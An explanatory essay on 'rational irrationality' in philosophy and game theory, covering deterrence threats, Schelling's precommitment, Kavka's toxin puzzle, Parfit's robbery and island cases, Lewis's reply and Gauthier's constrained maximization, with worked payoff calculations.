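# Rational Irrationality: Making Oneself an Agent Who Carries Out Threats

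## Why a threat can be useful to make and harmful to carry out

Philosophers use the phrase "rational irrationality" for the condition of an agent that has rationally caused itself to act irrationally. (Economists also use it for something different, the false beliefs that voters hold because those beliefs do them almost no harm.) The standard example is deterrence. A person may be safer if others expect her to strike back when they attack. She may therefore gain by making herself someone who would strike back, even though doing so after an attack would only add to her losses.

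The problem took its modern shape in Cold War strategy. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes how strategic thinkers in the 1950s conceded that a full nuclear exchange would be suicidal and hence irrational, but held that a serious threat of massive retaliation could still be rational if it was likely to prevent the attack that would set off the exchange. It is doubtful that real nuclear policy ever fit this description, as Kroon grants, but he assumes a case in which the threat is by far the best protection and carries only a minimal risk that the deterrer will have to use the weapons. He needs this assumption because the puzzle arises only when the threat is a good gamble, since making a bad one would plainly be a mistake.

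### Threats and warnings

The word "threat" covers two kinds of declaration. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police would be glad to do so, but if she tells him that she will shoot, doing so would probably ruin her as well as him. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) proposed calling the first kind a "warning" and keeping "threat" for the second.

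Philosophers now use "threat" to mean a declaration that one will do something unless another party complies, when doing it would be worse for both. If it would be worse only for the other party, the declaration is a warning.

A warning only has to inform the trespasser that the householder would be happy to telephone, because he can then predict that she will. With a threat, the better he understands her, the less he has to fear, because he can see that she would rather not carry it out. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the examples of threatening massive retaliation against small encroachments, threatening to bump a car that does not yield, and threatening a costly strike over a few cents an hour. In each case, the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it.

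### A defender and a challenger

Suppose that a defender holds something that a challenger would like to take. The challenger moves first and either attacks or leaves her alone. If he attacks, she either retaliates or lets it go. The payoffs are these:

| What happens | Defender gets | Challenger gets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 5 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 4 | 8 |
| Attack, then retaliation | 0 | 0 |

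The numbers measure how much each of them prefers one outcome to another, all things considered. The 0 in the bottom row already includes any satisfaction the defender would take in revenge.

Retaliation would cost the challenger 8 and the defender 4, so when she declares that she will retaliate she is making a threat and not giving a warning. Challengers attack an ordinary defender with probability 0.6. Now suppose that she could turn herself into a threat-fulfiller, an agent that always carries out its threats, even when it knows that this will be worse for it, and suppose that challengers would know it. They would then attack with probability 0.1. The expected value of each condition is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

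- Ordinary defender: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4
- Known threat-fulfiller: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0

An option is maximizing when its expected value, by the agent's own preferences, is at least as high as that of any alternative. If these two conditions are the only ones open to the defender, becoming a threat-fulfiller is the maximizing choice, by a margin of 2.6. But in one case out of ten the challenger attacks anyway. The defender then has to choose between an outcome worth 4 to her and one worth 0, and her new disposition leads her to take the 0, which leaves her 4 worse off than if she had not carried out the threat.

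If challengers only followed the payoffs in the table, they would always attack the ordinary defender, which gets them 8 rather than 5, and never attack the threat-fulfiller, which gets them 0 rather than 5. The example uses probabilities because some real challengers hold back for reasons of their own and others blunder. Schelling allows for a player who makes a mistake or an irrational move, and he points out that anyone who commits herself to a threat must then count the loss she will suffer if the other side does not heed it.

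Suppose that retaliation would leave the defender with −100 instead of 0. The challenger's payoffs would be the same, so he would be deterred just as before if he believed the threat. But the defender's expected value as a threat-fulfiller would fall to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, and she would do far better not to become one. A threat that is terrible to carry out can deter perfectly well and still be bad to be bound by, if there is even a modest chance that it fails.

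The benefit also depends on challengers noticing the change. If the defender became a threat-fulfiller and nobody noticed, challengers would still attack with probability 0.6, and she would expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.0, which is worse than the 6.4 she expected before the change. With the original payoffs, the change benefits her only if it lowers the probability of attack below 0.36. Philosophers call agents transparent when others can read their dispositions with certainty, and translucent when others can read them better than by guessing. The defender in this example is at least translucent.

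### Why nobody believes an ordinary maximizer

The defender cannot deter the challenger just by announcing that she will retaliate. Once he has attacked, she gets 4 if she lets it go and 0 if she retaliates. If she maximizes at every choice, she lets it go. The challenger knows her payoffs, so he can predict this before he moves. He therefore expects 8 if he attacks and 5 if he doesn't, and he attacks. Her announcement changes neither player's payoffs and gives him no reason to revise his prediction.

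A threat can deter the challenger even if he is unsure that she will carry it out. If he thinks that she will retaliate with probability *r*, attacking is worth 8 × (1 − *r*) to him, which is less than the 5 he gets from leaving her alone once *r* exceeds 0.375. He still needs some reason to think that she might retaliate even though she would plainly prefer not to.

Schelling works through a small game of the same form. One player, Column, moves first, and the other, Row, replies. Without a threat, Column makes the move he prefers and Row accepts a payoff of 1, because the only alternative is 0. If Row can commit in advance to answering that move with the reply that gives both players 0, Column gives way, because he then gets 1 instead of 0. The threat works only if Column believes that Row must carry it out; otherwise it is, in Schelling's words, "nothing at all to him".

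Schelling then raises the harm to Row and finds that the outcome stays the same. He was arguing against the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who thought a threat plausible only when it would hurt the threatened party more than the threatener. He is clearly right if the players have full information and make no mistakes, and he illustrates the point with people who threaten to blow themselves up over a window or a slice of toast. In the running example, where the threat has a 0.1 chance of failing, the harm to the threatener does matter, but it affects whether to make the threat, not whether a believed threat deters.

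### Schelling on the advantage of being bound

If the trouble is that the defender would still be free not to retaliate after an attack, she might do better with less freedom. Later writers credit Schelling with this observation. In the essay, he calls it a paradox that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself, and he describes ways to do this. One driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other, seeing this, has to yield. A union leader stirs up the members until he could not accept a lower wage even if he wanted to.

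His most careful example concerns a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller may not believe him if he just says so. He therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He now will not pay more, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract. The defender could likewise post a bond that she forfeits if she lets an attack go. The bond must be larger than 4. With a bond of 3, letting an attack go would still leave her with 1, which is better than the 0 she gets from retaliating, and challengers would see that. With a bond of 5, it would leave her with −1, so retaliation would become the maximizing option.

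Schelling notices that the seller can undo such an arrangement by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A change in the person would be harder to undo. Schelling remarks that a man at the door who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threatener might try to fake a passion for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to himself, though Schelling suspects that truly revengeful people will find this easiest. His general advice to someone who wants others to believe a convenient falsehood about him is to make it true.

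In the later book, Schelling draws the conclusion that philosophers went on to study: "It may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational." He says one could evade extortion by drugging one's brain, or equally well by breaking the hand one uses to sign cheques. He adds that a theorist can, if he wishes, describe several of these defences as impairments of rationality. That description is loose, because a broken hand removes an option but leaves judgment intact, while the drug damages judgment itself. The difference does not matter for Schelling's purposes, since both change what the extortionist can expect, but philosophers have cared much more about it.

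In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) begins from Schelling's point that a deterrer may be better off irrational, with fewer options, or with less information. He then asks what happens when the deterrer has only an intention to rely on. He concedes that bluffing will generally be promising. In the hard cases, the other side would probably see through a bluff, perhaps because the deterrer lies badly or the other side has spies, so the deterrer has to actually intend to carry out the threat.

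Kavka calls an intention of this kind self-stultifying because, if it works, no attack comes and the defender never does what she intended to do. Usually a person intends to do something because she wants to do it or wants what it leads to. The defender wants to have the intention but has no wish to carry it out. She wants its "autonomous effects", Kavka's term for the effects an intention has whether or not anyone acts on it.

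### The toxin puzzle

A few years later, in *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) found the same gap in a case with no opponent. A billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which you will already have won or lost by the afternoon. Since you know tonight that you will then have no good reason to drink it, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy (2009) sets out the reasoning in seven steps, ending with the conclusion that you cannot form the intention and so cannot win the money.

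According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention to drink just by deciding to. In one respect, this case isolates the problem better than deterrence does, because the person who wins the million is certain to face the choice the next afternoon, while a defender can hope that her threat will work and she will never have to decide whether to carry it out.

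### What is in dispute

In one case in ten, a challenger attacks the defender even though she has made herself a threat-fulfiller. Most of the philosophers in this debate say that, on the stipulated numbers (9.0 against 6.4), it was still rational for her to make the change, though Kroon notes that some theorists think no situation could make it rational to threaten nuclear retaliation.

Whether it is rational for her to retaliate now is a separate question. If only the options still open to her matter, restraint seems clearly rational, because it gives her 4 and retaliation gives her 0. Anyone who defends retaliation has to argue that its rationality should not be judged by those options alone.

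The theories mainly disagree about whether the rationality of the change makes the act rational too. Levy formulates a principle that implies it does. If it is rational for me to intend to do something in circumstances that I foresee, then it is rational for me to do it when those circumstances arrive, whatever I then prefer. The obvious objection is that the reason for the intention is not a reason for the act. A million dollars was a reason to intend to drink, but drinking earns nothing. Similarly, the defender had reason to change because doing so lowered the probability of attack from 0.6 to 0.1, but retaliating after an attack does nothing to lower it. Levy finds the objection decisive. Others think that it begs the question, because it assumes that one must judge each act by its own consequences and never as part of a plan that was worth adopting as a whole.

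A defender who makes herself someone who would retaliate may have formed an intention, acquired a disposition, or adopted a policy. An intention is a commitment she reached by deciding and could in principle reconsider. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, which she could have acquired through a drug or years of training without deciding anything about this particular attack. A policy is a rule for what she will do in each situation she may meet. Kavka insists that a person can have one of these without the others. He allows that some exceptional people might, by an effort of will, pledge to retaliate and so give themselves a real disposition to do it. He denies that this would be a rational intention, because a rational intention has to be based in the right way on the agent's view of the reasons for the act, and the defender sees no good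 reason to retaliate.

How she committed herself to retaliating affects whether it can be called irrational. If she has wired up a doomsday device, a mechanism that retaliates automatically once triggered, then she does nothing after the attack that could be called rational or irrational. If she has come to want revenge for its own sake, the 4 and the 0 no longer describe her preferences, and retaliating may be what a maximizer with her new preferences would do.

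## Parfit, Kavka and Lewis: rational to become a threat-fulfiller, irrational to carry out the threat

One answer to the defender's problem is that it was rational for her to make herself a threat-fulfiller but would be irrational for her to retaliate. Becoming a threat-fulfiller raised her expected value, but retaliating after an attack would only add to her losses. The two acts happen at different times and have different effects, so one can be rational even if the other isn't.

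In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) developed this answer through imagined cases. Kavka had already argued for a moral version of it, and in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) defended it against the charge that it is inconsistent.

Parfit discusses the question using what he calls the Self-interest Theory. On this theory, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his life go as well as possible for him. It is irrational for him to do what he believes will be worse for him, and where there is risk he should choose whatever brings the greatest expected benefit. This is close to the maximizing standard applied to the defender, except that it counts her interests instead of her preferences, and we can suppose here that the two coincide. Parfit thinks we should reject the Self-interest Theory, but not on the ground that it can make it rational to cause oneself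 to act irrationally.

### The robbery

Parfit calls his first case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who cannot arrive in less than fifteen minutes. The man orders the owner to open the safe that holds his gold. He says that unless he gets the gold within five minutes, he will start shooting the owner's children, one by one.

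If the owner hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family anyway, because they could tell the police the make and number of his car. If the owner refuses, the robber may well kill one child to show that he means what he says. The owner has read *The Strategy of Conflict*, and before the robber can stop him, he drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, saying that he loves his children and inviting the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the owner cries out that he is in agony and asks the robber to go on.

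The robber's threats could work only because the owner wanted to avoid pain and the loss of his children, and could see that opening the safe was the way to avoid them. Now that the owner has taken the drug, threats no longer influence him, so the robber cannot get the safe open and can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill anyone before he goes, because a man in this state is unlikely to write down the number of the robber's car. The owner may hurt himself or his children before the police come, but he has no gun, and this risk is small compared with the risk that the robber would have killed them all.

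Parfit claims that, on any plausible theory of rationality, it was rational to take the drug. He also claims that what the owner does while drugged is irrational. David Gauthier objected that the owner's ravings are useful, and so not irrational, because they persuade the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit answered in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) by supposing that the robber sees the owner drink the drug and already knows what it does, so the owner's crazy acts do no good.

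Parfit uses the case to argue against the principle that if it is rational for someone to give himself a motive, and would be irrational for him to get rid of it, then it cannot be irrational for him to act on it. It is rational for the owner to make himself irrational, and it would be irrational for him to bring himself back to his senses while the robber is in the house. Yet he acts very irrationally in this state, so the principle is false.

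This is convincing, but the drug makes the case less useful. Someone could reply that a man who is out of his mind is not acting irrationally, because he is no longer guided by reasons, good or bad, so there is nothing to assess. He would then be more like the defender who has wired up a doomsday device. To answer this, we need a case in which the agent knows what she is doing.

### Kate and the price worth paying

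Parfit gives such a case. Kate is a writer who wants most of all to write the best books she can. Because she wants this so strongly, she finds her work rewarding, but she also often works until she collapses with exhaustion and is then depressed for a time. Kate believes that whatever would make her happiest is best for her, and she knows that if she worked less hard, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier. But she would work less hard only if she cared much less about her books, and then she would find her work boring, which would be worse for her on the whole.

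When Kate overworks, she freely does what she believes is worse for her. By her own theory, this is irrational. But she denies that *she* is irrational, because she is acting on motives that it would be irrational for her to lose. She accepts her occasional irrational acts because she thinks the benefits of caring about her work outweigh them.

We can make the same calculation for the defender. She would do best if challengers expected retaliation while she remained free to let an attack go, which would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. But we are supposing that she cannot deceive them, so they would know if she were free to let attacks go. Her actual disposition is worth 9.0. Being feared therefore raises her expected payoff by 3.0 from the 6.4 she started with, and the willingness to act irrationally that makes her feared lowers it by 0.4.

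Parfit calls people "rationally irrational" when they act irrationally because of a state that it was rational for them to bring about or to keep. The phrase covers rather different conditions. The drugged owner rationally makes himself irrational for a few minutes. Kate's mind is unimpaired, and she acts irrationally only now and then. Parfit thinks that people like her can regard the irrationality of these acts with complacency.

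Parfit calls a person "never self-denying" if she never does what she believes will be worse for her. The Self-interest Theory implies both that this is the supremely rational disposition and that Kate would be irrational to acquire it. Parfit replies that these claims don't conflict, because calling a disposition supremely rational is not recommending it. The theory gives each person the aim that her life go well, and being rational is part of that aim only if it is one of the things that make her life go better. If Kate would be worse off as someone who was never self-denying, the theory implies that she should not become such a person. It would be odd to blame the theory for the bad effects of a disposition that it implies she should not have. Parfit compares this to criticizing a doctor whose patient dies after refusing his advice to move to a healthier climate.

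### The island

In Parfit's other main case, two people share a desert island. Both are transparent, and neither is ever self-denying. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other to work as his slave by regularly threatening to explode it. The slave would gain nothing by killing him, because the bomb will explode automatically unless the master keeps dialling a secret number. The only limit on the master's power is that he must leave the slave's life worth living, since otherwise the slave would lose nothing by refusing.

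The slave escapes by making himself a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, even when he knows that ignoring them will be worse for him. The master can see this change. He knows that if he makes another threat, the slave will ignore it, and that he himself will then carry it out and die. So he has every reason to stop making threats. There is a small risk that he will make one anyway, but the slave is almost certain to gain his freedom. It is therefore rational for the slave to make the change. Parfit also assumes that the slave could not become a threat-ignorer without coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. If so, it is rational for him to give himself this belief as well.

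Then they both have bad luck. The slave, now free, has just picked a coconut. The master wants it, forgets for a moment that the other man has changed, and says he will blow them both up unless he gets it. The other man knows that the master always carries out his threats, but he also believes it is rational to ignore threats. He keeps the coconut, and the bomb kills them both.

Parfit thinks it was irrational to keep the coconut, because the man knew that doing so would be disastrous for him and better for no one. We can again call the man himself rationally irrational, since he was acting on a belief he had been right to acquire. But the belief isn't true just because he was right to acquire it. Parfit therefore rejects the principle that an act is rational if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that it is.

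This case avoids the difficulty about the drug, because the man with the coconut is sane. He understands his situation perfectly and draws the right conclusion from what he believes. His only mistake is a belief about rationality that he gave himself because it was useful. But the case will not persuade someone who thinks, as Gauthier at first did, that the man was right to keep the coconut. That person needs an argument against the principle that does not rest on the verdict about the coconut.

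### Useful beliefs and true beliefs

Parfit has an argument of this kind. Suppose that I am fatally ill and pay a hypnotist to make me believe that I am healthy. The belief may do me good, but it is false, and I could not keep it if I remembered how I got it, because I would see that I had no evidence for it. Parfit thinks the same is true of beliefs about rationality. If I pay the hypnotist to make me believe that it is rational to keep promises that do me more harm than good, he will also have to make me forget how I got that belief.

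Some philosophers argue that we would all do better if we believed it rational to keep costly promises, that the Self-interest Theory therefore implies that we should acquire this belief, and that this supports the belief. Parfit replies that it gives the belief no support, whether or not the theory is true. The Self-interest Theory implies that keeping such promises is irrational, so if the theory is true, the belief is false. If the theory is false, the belief may be true, but it isn't supported by the fact that a false theory implies we should acquire it. Similarly, if some false theory of rationality implied that we should make ourselves believe that the Earth is flat, that would be no evidence that the Earth is flat.

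The dilemma protects the Self-interest Theory from one objection but suggests another, that something is wrong with a theory if following it would lead us all to stop believing it. Parfit calls such a theory "self-effacing" and denies that this is a defect. The Self-interest Theory is about what we have reason to do, and causing ourselves to have a belief is one of the things we can do. It may be better for us to have false beliefs, including false beliefs about rationality. If the people on the island would live longer or more freely by believing something else, then by changing their beliefs they follow the theory and achieve the aim it gives them. Parfit admits that this would make the truth about rationality "depressingly convoluted", but he sees no reason to assume that the truth must be simple.

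He supports this with a fantasy about Satan. Suppose Satan knows which theory of rationality is best and cannot change that, but can arrange for anyone who believes it to do badly by its own standards. It would then be better for us not to believe the theory, but it would still be the best one, because the bad effects of believing it would be due to Satan.

This seems right if a theory of rationality can be true whatever follows from believing it. Parfit is more cautious about morality. Some philosophers regard morality as a social product and say that a moral theory is acceptable only if everybody could publicly accept it. Parfit concedes that, on their view, no acceptable moral theory could be self-effacing, and he leaves open whether they are right. Someone who took a similar view of rationality would not have to accept his defence of the Self-interest Theory.

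### Kavka on why a good person might have to corrupt himself

Parfit's owner drinks a drug, and the slave makes himself into a threat-ignorer by means Parfit does not describe. Neither changes simply by deciding to. In another of Parfit's examples, a driver whose car has broken down in a desert promises a stranger a reward for taking him home. The driver is transparent and never self-denying, and both of them know that once he is home, paying will be worse for him. Deciding now to pay would help him, but he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do, so he spends the night in the desert.

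Kavka had reached the same obstacle in his 1978 paper on deterrence, where he was mainly concerned with morality. He imagines a defender who satisfies four conditions:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack, the defender probably has to intend to retaliate in a way that would harm innocent people.
- If the defender has this intention, it will very likely prevent the attack.
- The harm that retaliation would do is very large, but roughly equal to or smaller than the harm that the attack would do.
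- If the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka adds the moral premise that when a very great deal is at stake, we ought to do whatever has the highest expected utility. He restricts this premise so that non-utilitarians might accept it. It applies only when the aim is to prevent a great harm, when people will probably suffer serious injustice if we do nothing, and when there is at most a small risk that we will do something of a kind that is always wrong, such as deliberately killing the innocent. Given all this, it is right for the defender to form the intention to retaliate, although it would still be wrong to retaliate. So it can be right to intend to do what one knows would be wrong.

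Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good defender cannot have this intention, because there are conclusive moral reasons against retaliating. If the defender does not treat them as conclusive reasons for him, he is not a good person. If he does, but is still disposed to retaliate because something else moves him more strongly, he is not rational. A good and rational person can see that he ought to form the intention, but he cannot form it because he is good and rational.

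Kavka explains the puzzle by saying that an intention we deliberately form belongs to two actions, as the last stage of forming the intention and the first stage of carrying it out. We can therefore ask both whether forming it served our ends and whether it fits our reasons for doing what we intend. The answers usually agree, but in the defender's case they differ.

If the defender cannot form the intention as he is, he has to become someone who can. Kavka compares him with strategists who hand control of the weapons to a machine or to someone known to be vengeful. If he has neither, the defender can use his own future self. He would have to start a process, such as a programme of re-education, that he hopes will make him care more about retribution than about the lives of innocent people. He would be treating himself as an object for outside influences to shape. Kavka points out that people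 do this in ordinary life, as when a lazy but ambitious student enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. But the defender would be deliberately making himself a worse person, which most people think is among the vilest things one can do.

A natural objection is that good people are bad at becoming wicked, so the defender would do better to bluff. Kavka replies that the defender can try to change himself while bluffing, and keep bluffing if he fails. If the attack is terrible enough, even a small extra chance of preventing it makes trying to change worthwhile. Kavka also considers a defender who is already vengeful. The argument implies that it would be wrong for this defender to reform, which is just as strange.

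Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of a justified sacrifice of one's moral integrity makes no sense, because if the sacrifice is justified, one's integrity is intact. Kavka replies that a person can lose his virtue without doing anything wrong at the time. Such a person may be right to begin a process of re-education that later makes him a worse person.

Parfit offers a case that should persuade people who distrust Kavka's moral premise. An enemy threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The enemy will later use the film to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes, and the man knows he will help rather than lose his career. Most people would say that he ought to let the enemy make the film, since this is the only way to save his children, but that he acts wrongly later when he helps with the crimes merely to save his career. So they already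 accept that a person can be right to cause himself to act wrongly later.

### Lewis on judging two acts and one person

Lewis agrees with Kavka, and he separates the question of instrumental rationality from the question of morality. Instrumental rationality concerns what serves a person's ends, whatever they are. If those ends are good and urgent enough, it is morally right to pursue them rationally and wrong not to, so it makes no difference which question we ask.

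Gauthier had argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis disagrees: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He approves of the first and condemns the second, and he sees no inconsistency because these are opposite judgments about different things. He considers each on its merits instead of inferring that both are rational or both irrational. He says it is sad that forming the intention, which one should do, might cause one to retaliate, which one should not.

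In a footnote, Lewis raises a better objection on Gauthier's behalf. To give yourself an intention, you have to give yourself something that would move you to act, and this seems to be a desire. If you now desire to retaliate, retaliating satisfies one of your desires, so it looks instrumentally rational after all. Lewis answers that it is rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire does not fit with the rest of what you want, and acting on it does not serve your desires as a whole.

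Lewis's verdict holds for the defender if she has only added one desire for revenge to otherwise unchanged preferences, because retaliating would still leave her at 0 instead of 4 when everything she cares about is counted. It fails if she has changed her preferences so thoroughly that, all things considered, she now prefers to retaliate.

Lewis then worries that he has made things too easy by judging only the two acts, when one person performs both. If nuclear deterrence really were as the paradox describes it, the officers in the missile fields would be both benefactors and fiends. They would have done the best they could to protect their country, but they would also be ready to massacre huge numbers of people, most of them powerless subjects of the enemy's government, when they had no country left to protect.

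Lewis answers that such a person "does right and would do wrong", and is simply a strange mixture of good and evil. Only God would need a single verdict on him, if there were a last judgment, because God would have to send the whole man to Heaven or to Hell. Someone who has deliberately corrupted himself is easier to judge, because he was good before and is evil afterwards. Lewis thinks people would more likely just neglect to improve themselves. Good and evil would then have been mixed in them all along, and we would have to judge different sides of the same person at the same time.

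This works only if we can separate the sides, and Lewis doubts that we always can. He thinks some vengefulness is inseparable from loving one's country, and he would not reproach a patriot for it. But he thinks we can condemn a readiness to kill the enemy's victims without condemning the love of country that goes with it.

The title of the paper comes from a similar puzzle for Christians. The Devil offers to save seven other souls in exchange for yours. If you accept, you seem to become both a hero and a damned soul. Lewis says that a Christian should reject the example, because the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation. He makes a similar objection to applying the paradox to real nuclear deterrence. After an attack, no commander could know that only vengeance was left, because he would not know how much of his country survived or whether a counterattack might help end the war. Lewis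 also thinks that an intention to counterattack only if it would be right to do so is frightening enough to deter. If so, nobody needs the paradoxical intention, and it would be wrong to form it. This is a reason to keep the paradox out of arguments about nuclear policy, but it does not change his verdict on the imagined cases.

### The cost of the view

If Parfit, Kavka and Lewis are right, the defender cannot guarantee that she will never act irrationally. If she stays as she is, she gives up an expected gain of 2.6, which is irrational. If she becomes a threat-fulfiller, she will act irrationally whenever a threat fails. She may be lucky, since in nine cases out of ten no attack comes and she never has to retaliate. Kate cannot count on such luck, because the same motives that make her life go well regularly make her overwork.

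One might conclude from these verdicts that something is wrong with the Self-interest Theory. If nobody could always do what she ought to do according to the theory, then it requires the impossible, which conflicts with the common view that "ought" implies "can".

Parfit first replies by returning to the robbery. It would be irrational for the owner not to take the drug, but if he takes it, he will act irrationally, so at least one of his acts will be irrational whatever he does. Parfit thinks that any plausible theory has this result, so it is no objection to the Self-interest Theory. But not everyone will accept both verdicts. Some people think that a drugged man is beyond rational assessment, and others think that acts are rational when they come from a rational disposition. Both groups will say that the owner avoids irrationality by taking the drug, and that the example assumes what Parfit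 needs to show.

His other reply, about what "can" means, is more persuasive. After an attack, the defender can let it go in the sense that only her own disposition prevents her. Parfit argues that this is the sense that matters. Suppose that our desires and dispositions always cause what we do. If people were excused whenever they could not have acted differently given their desires, nobody would ever act irrationally or wrongly, which is absurd. So when we say that the defender ought to have let the attack go, we mean that she could have done so if her desires or dispositions had been different.

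If our desires do not always determine what we do, the defender might hold back from carrying out her threat by an effort of will. Parfit says that this would be very hard, and that it would be irrational to make it easier, because she would then lose the disposition that protects her. He concludes that if she fails to hold back, she is irrational only in a very weak sense.

She can therefore do each of the acts that the theory requires, but she can't do all of them, because she can't have the disposition that is best for her and also always act like someone who lacks it. In his later reply to Gauthier, Parfit adds that since she cannot do everything the theory calls rational, she must do the best she can, which is to acquire the disposition.

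A critic may still object that it is unfair to judge someone irrational no matter what she does. Parfit discusses the moral form of this objection through Clare, who believes that we ought always to do what makes the outcome best. She benefits her own child when she could have benefited a stranger much more. By her own theory she acts wrongly, but she acts out of love for her child, and it would be wrong for her to lose that love. Clare says the most plausible part of "ought implies can" is that a person should always be able to avoid deserving blame. She can avoid deserving blame, because her act is blameless wrongdoing. Similarly, the defender can avoid being an irrational person, even though she cannot be sure of avoiding irrational acts.

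Whether the retaliation is irrational still matters, even if we shouldn't criticize the defender for it and she was right to make herself someone who would retaliate. She might find at the last moment that her disposition is weaker than she thought. On Parfit's view, she should then let the attack go and keep the 4. Likewise, the man on the island should hand over the coconut if he can bring himself to do it, and he will live. Anyone who thinks that retaliating and refusing are rational because it was rational to become disposed to do so has to give the opposite advice.

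The same advice makes the view awkward for the defender to hold. If she believes that retaliation would be irrational, she has a reason to look for a way to avoid it once an attack comes, and challengers who can tell what she is thinking may notice this beforehand. She may then have to change her beliefs as well as her disposition, as the slave did. Parfit would regard this as a case in which she was better off not believing the truth, not as an objection to the view.

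## Gauthier's first view: a rational policy makes its acts rational

A defender who believes that retaliation would be irrational may find it hard to remain someone who would retaliate. On David Gauthier's first view, she need not believe this, because if it was rational for her to adopt the disposition to retaliate, it is also rational for her to act on it when a challenger attacks, even though retaliating gets her 0 and letting the attack go would get her 4.

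Gauthier cared more about agreements than about threats. He wanted to show that a self-interested person can have reason to keep an agreement even when she would gain by breaking it. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, describes this as an attempt to justify voluntary compliance with moral principles from instrumental rationality alone. Gauthier began this project in 1975, applied it to nuclear deterrence in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), and stated it most fully in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His argument for retaliating has the same structure as his argument for keeping agreements, but it is more plausible for agreements.

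### Straightforward and constrained maximizers

In *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Mintoff (1993) explains Gauthier's problem with an example from Hobbes. Two armed and suspicious people must each decide whether to give up using force against the other. Each does better by keeping the use of force, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both gave it up than if neither did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. They can agree to give up force, but nobody can make them keep the agreement, and each still does better by breaking it.

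Gauthier asks what kind of agent it is best to be. A straightforward maximizer takes the maximizing option at every choice, so he keeps an agreement only when keeping it is best for him. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those she expects to cooperate, even when defecting would be better for her. Mintoff explains that such an agent estimates how likely the others are to do their part, and cooperates only if she then expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated.

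Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes how Gauthier compares two arguments about transparent agents, one for straight maximization and one for constrained maximization, and endorses the second. In the first, the straightforward maximizer does better because he can cooperate whenever that benefits him and exploit people whenever that does. But this argument holds other people's behaviour fixed. If they can see that he is a straightforward maximizer, they won't cooperate with him, and he will have nobody to exploit.

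### When constrained maximization pays

Real people are at best translucent, so a constrained maximizer will sometimes fail to recognise a possible partner, and will sometimes trust someone who exploits her. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier works out how well people must be able to read each other for constrained maximization to pay. He sets the value of exploiting someone at 1 and the value of falling victim to an exploiter at 0. Mutual cooperation is worth *u''* to each party and mutual defection is worth *u'*, where *u''* is the larger and both lie between 0 and 1. He also needs three probabilities:

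- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the probability that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she fails to recognise him but he recognises her, so that he exploits her.
- *r* is the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population, and so the probability of meeting one.

In every other meeting, both parties defect and get *u'*.

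A constrained maximizer therefore expects *u'*, plus what she gains from successful cooperation, minus what she loses to exploiters. She meets another of her kind and cooperates with probability *rp*, which gains her *u'' − u'*. She meets an exploiter who takes advantage of her with probability *(1 − r)q*, which costs her the whole of *u'*. A straightforward maximizer expects *u'* plus what he gains by exploiting people. He does this with probability *rq*, and it gains him *1 − u'* each time. So the two expected values are:

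- Constrained maximizer: *u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'*
- Straightforward maximizer: *u' + rq(1 − u')*

The first is larger when *rp(u'' − u')* is greater than *rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'*. Dividing both sides by *rq(u'' − u')* gives Gauthier's condition:

*p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')]*

The left side compares how readily constrained maximizers find each other with how readily they fall for exploiters. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects what constrained maximizers lose to exploiters and grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

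Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 2/3, mutual defection is worth 1/3, and half the population are constrained maximizers. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a constrained maximizer expects about 0.43 and a straightforward maximizer expects 0.40. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, the constrained maximizer expects about 0.38 and the straightforward maximizer about 0.43, so becoming constrained would be a mistake. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, *p* must be more than eleven times *q*, and even if almost everyone is, it must be more than twice *q*. When everyone is transparent, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, and constrained maximizers do better as long as there are any others to meet.

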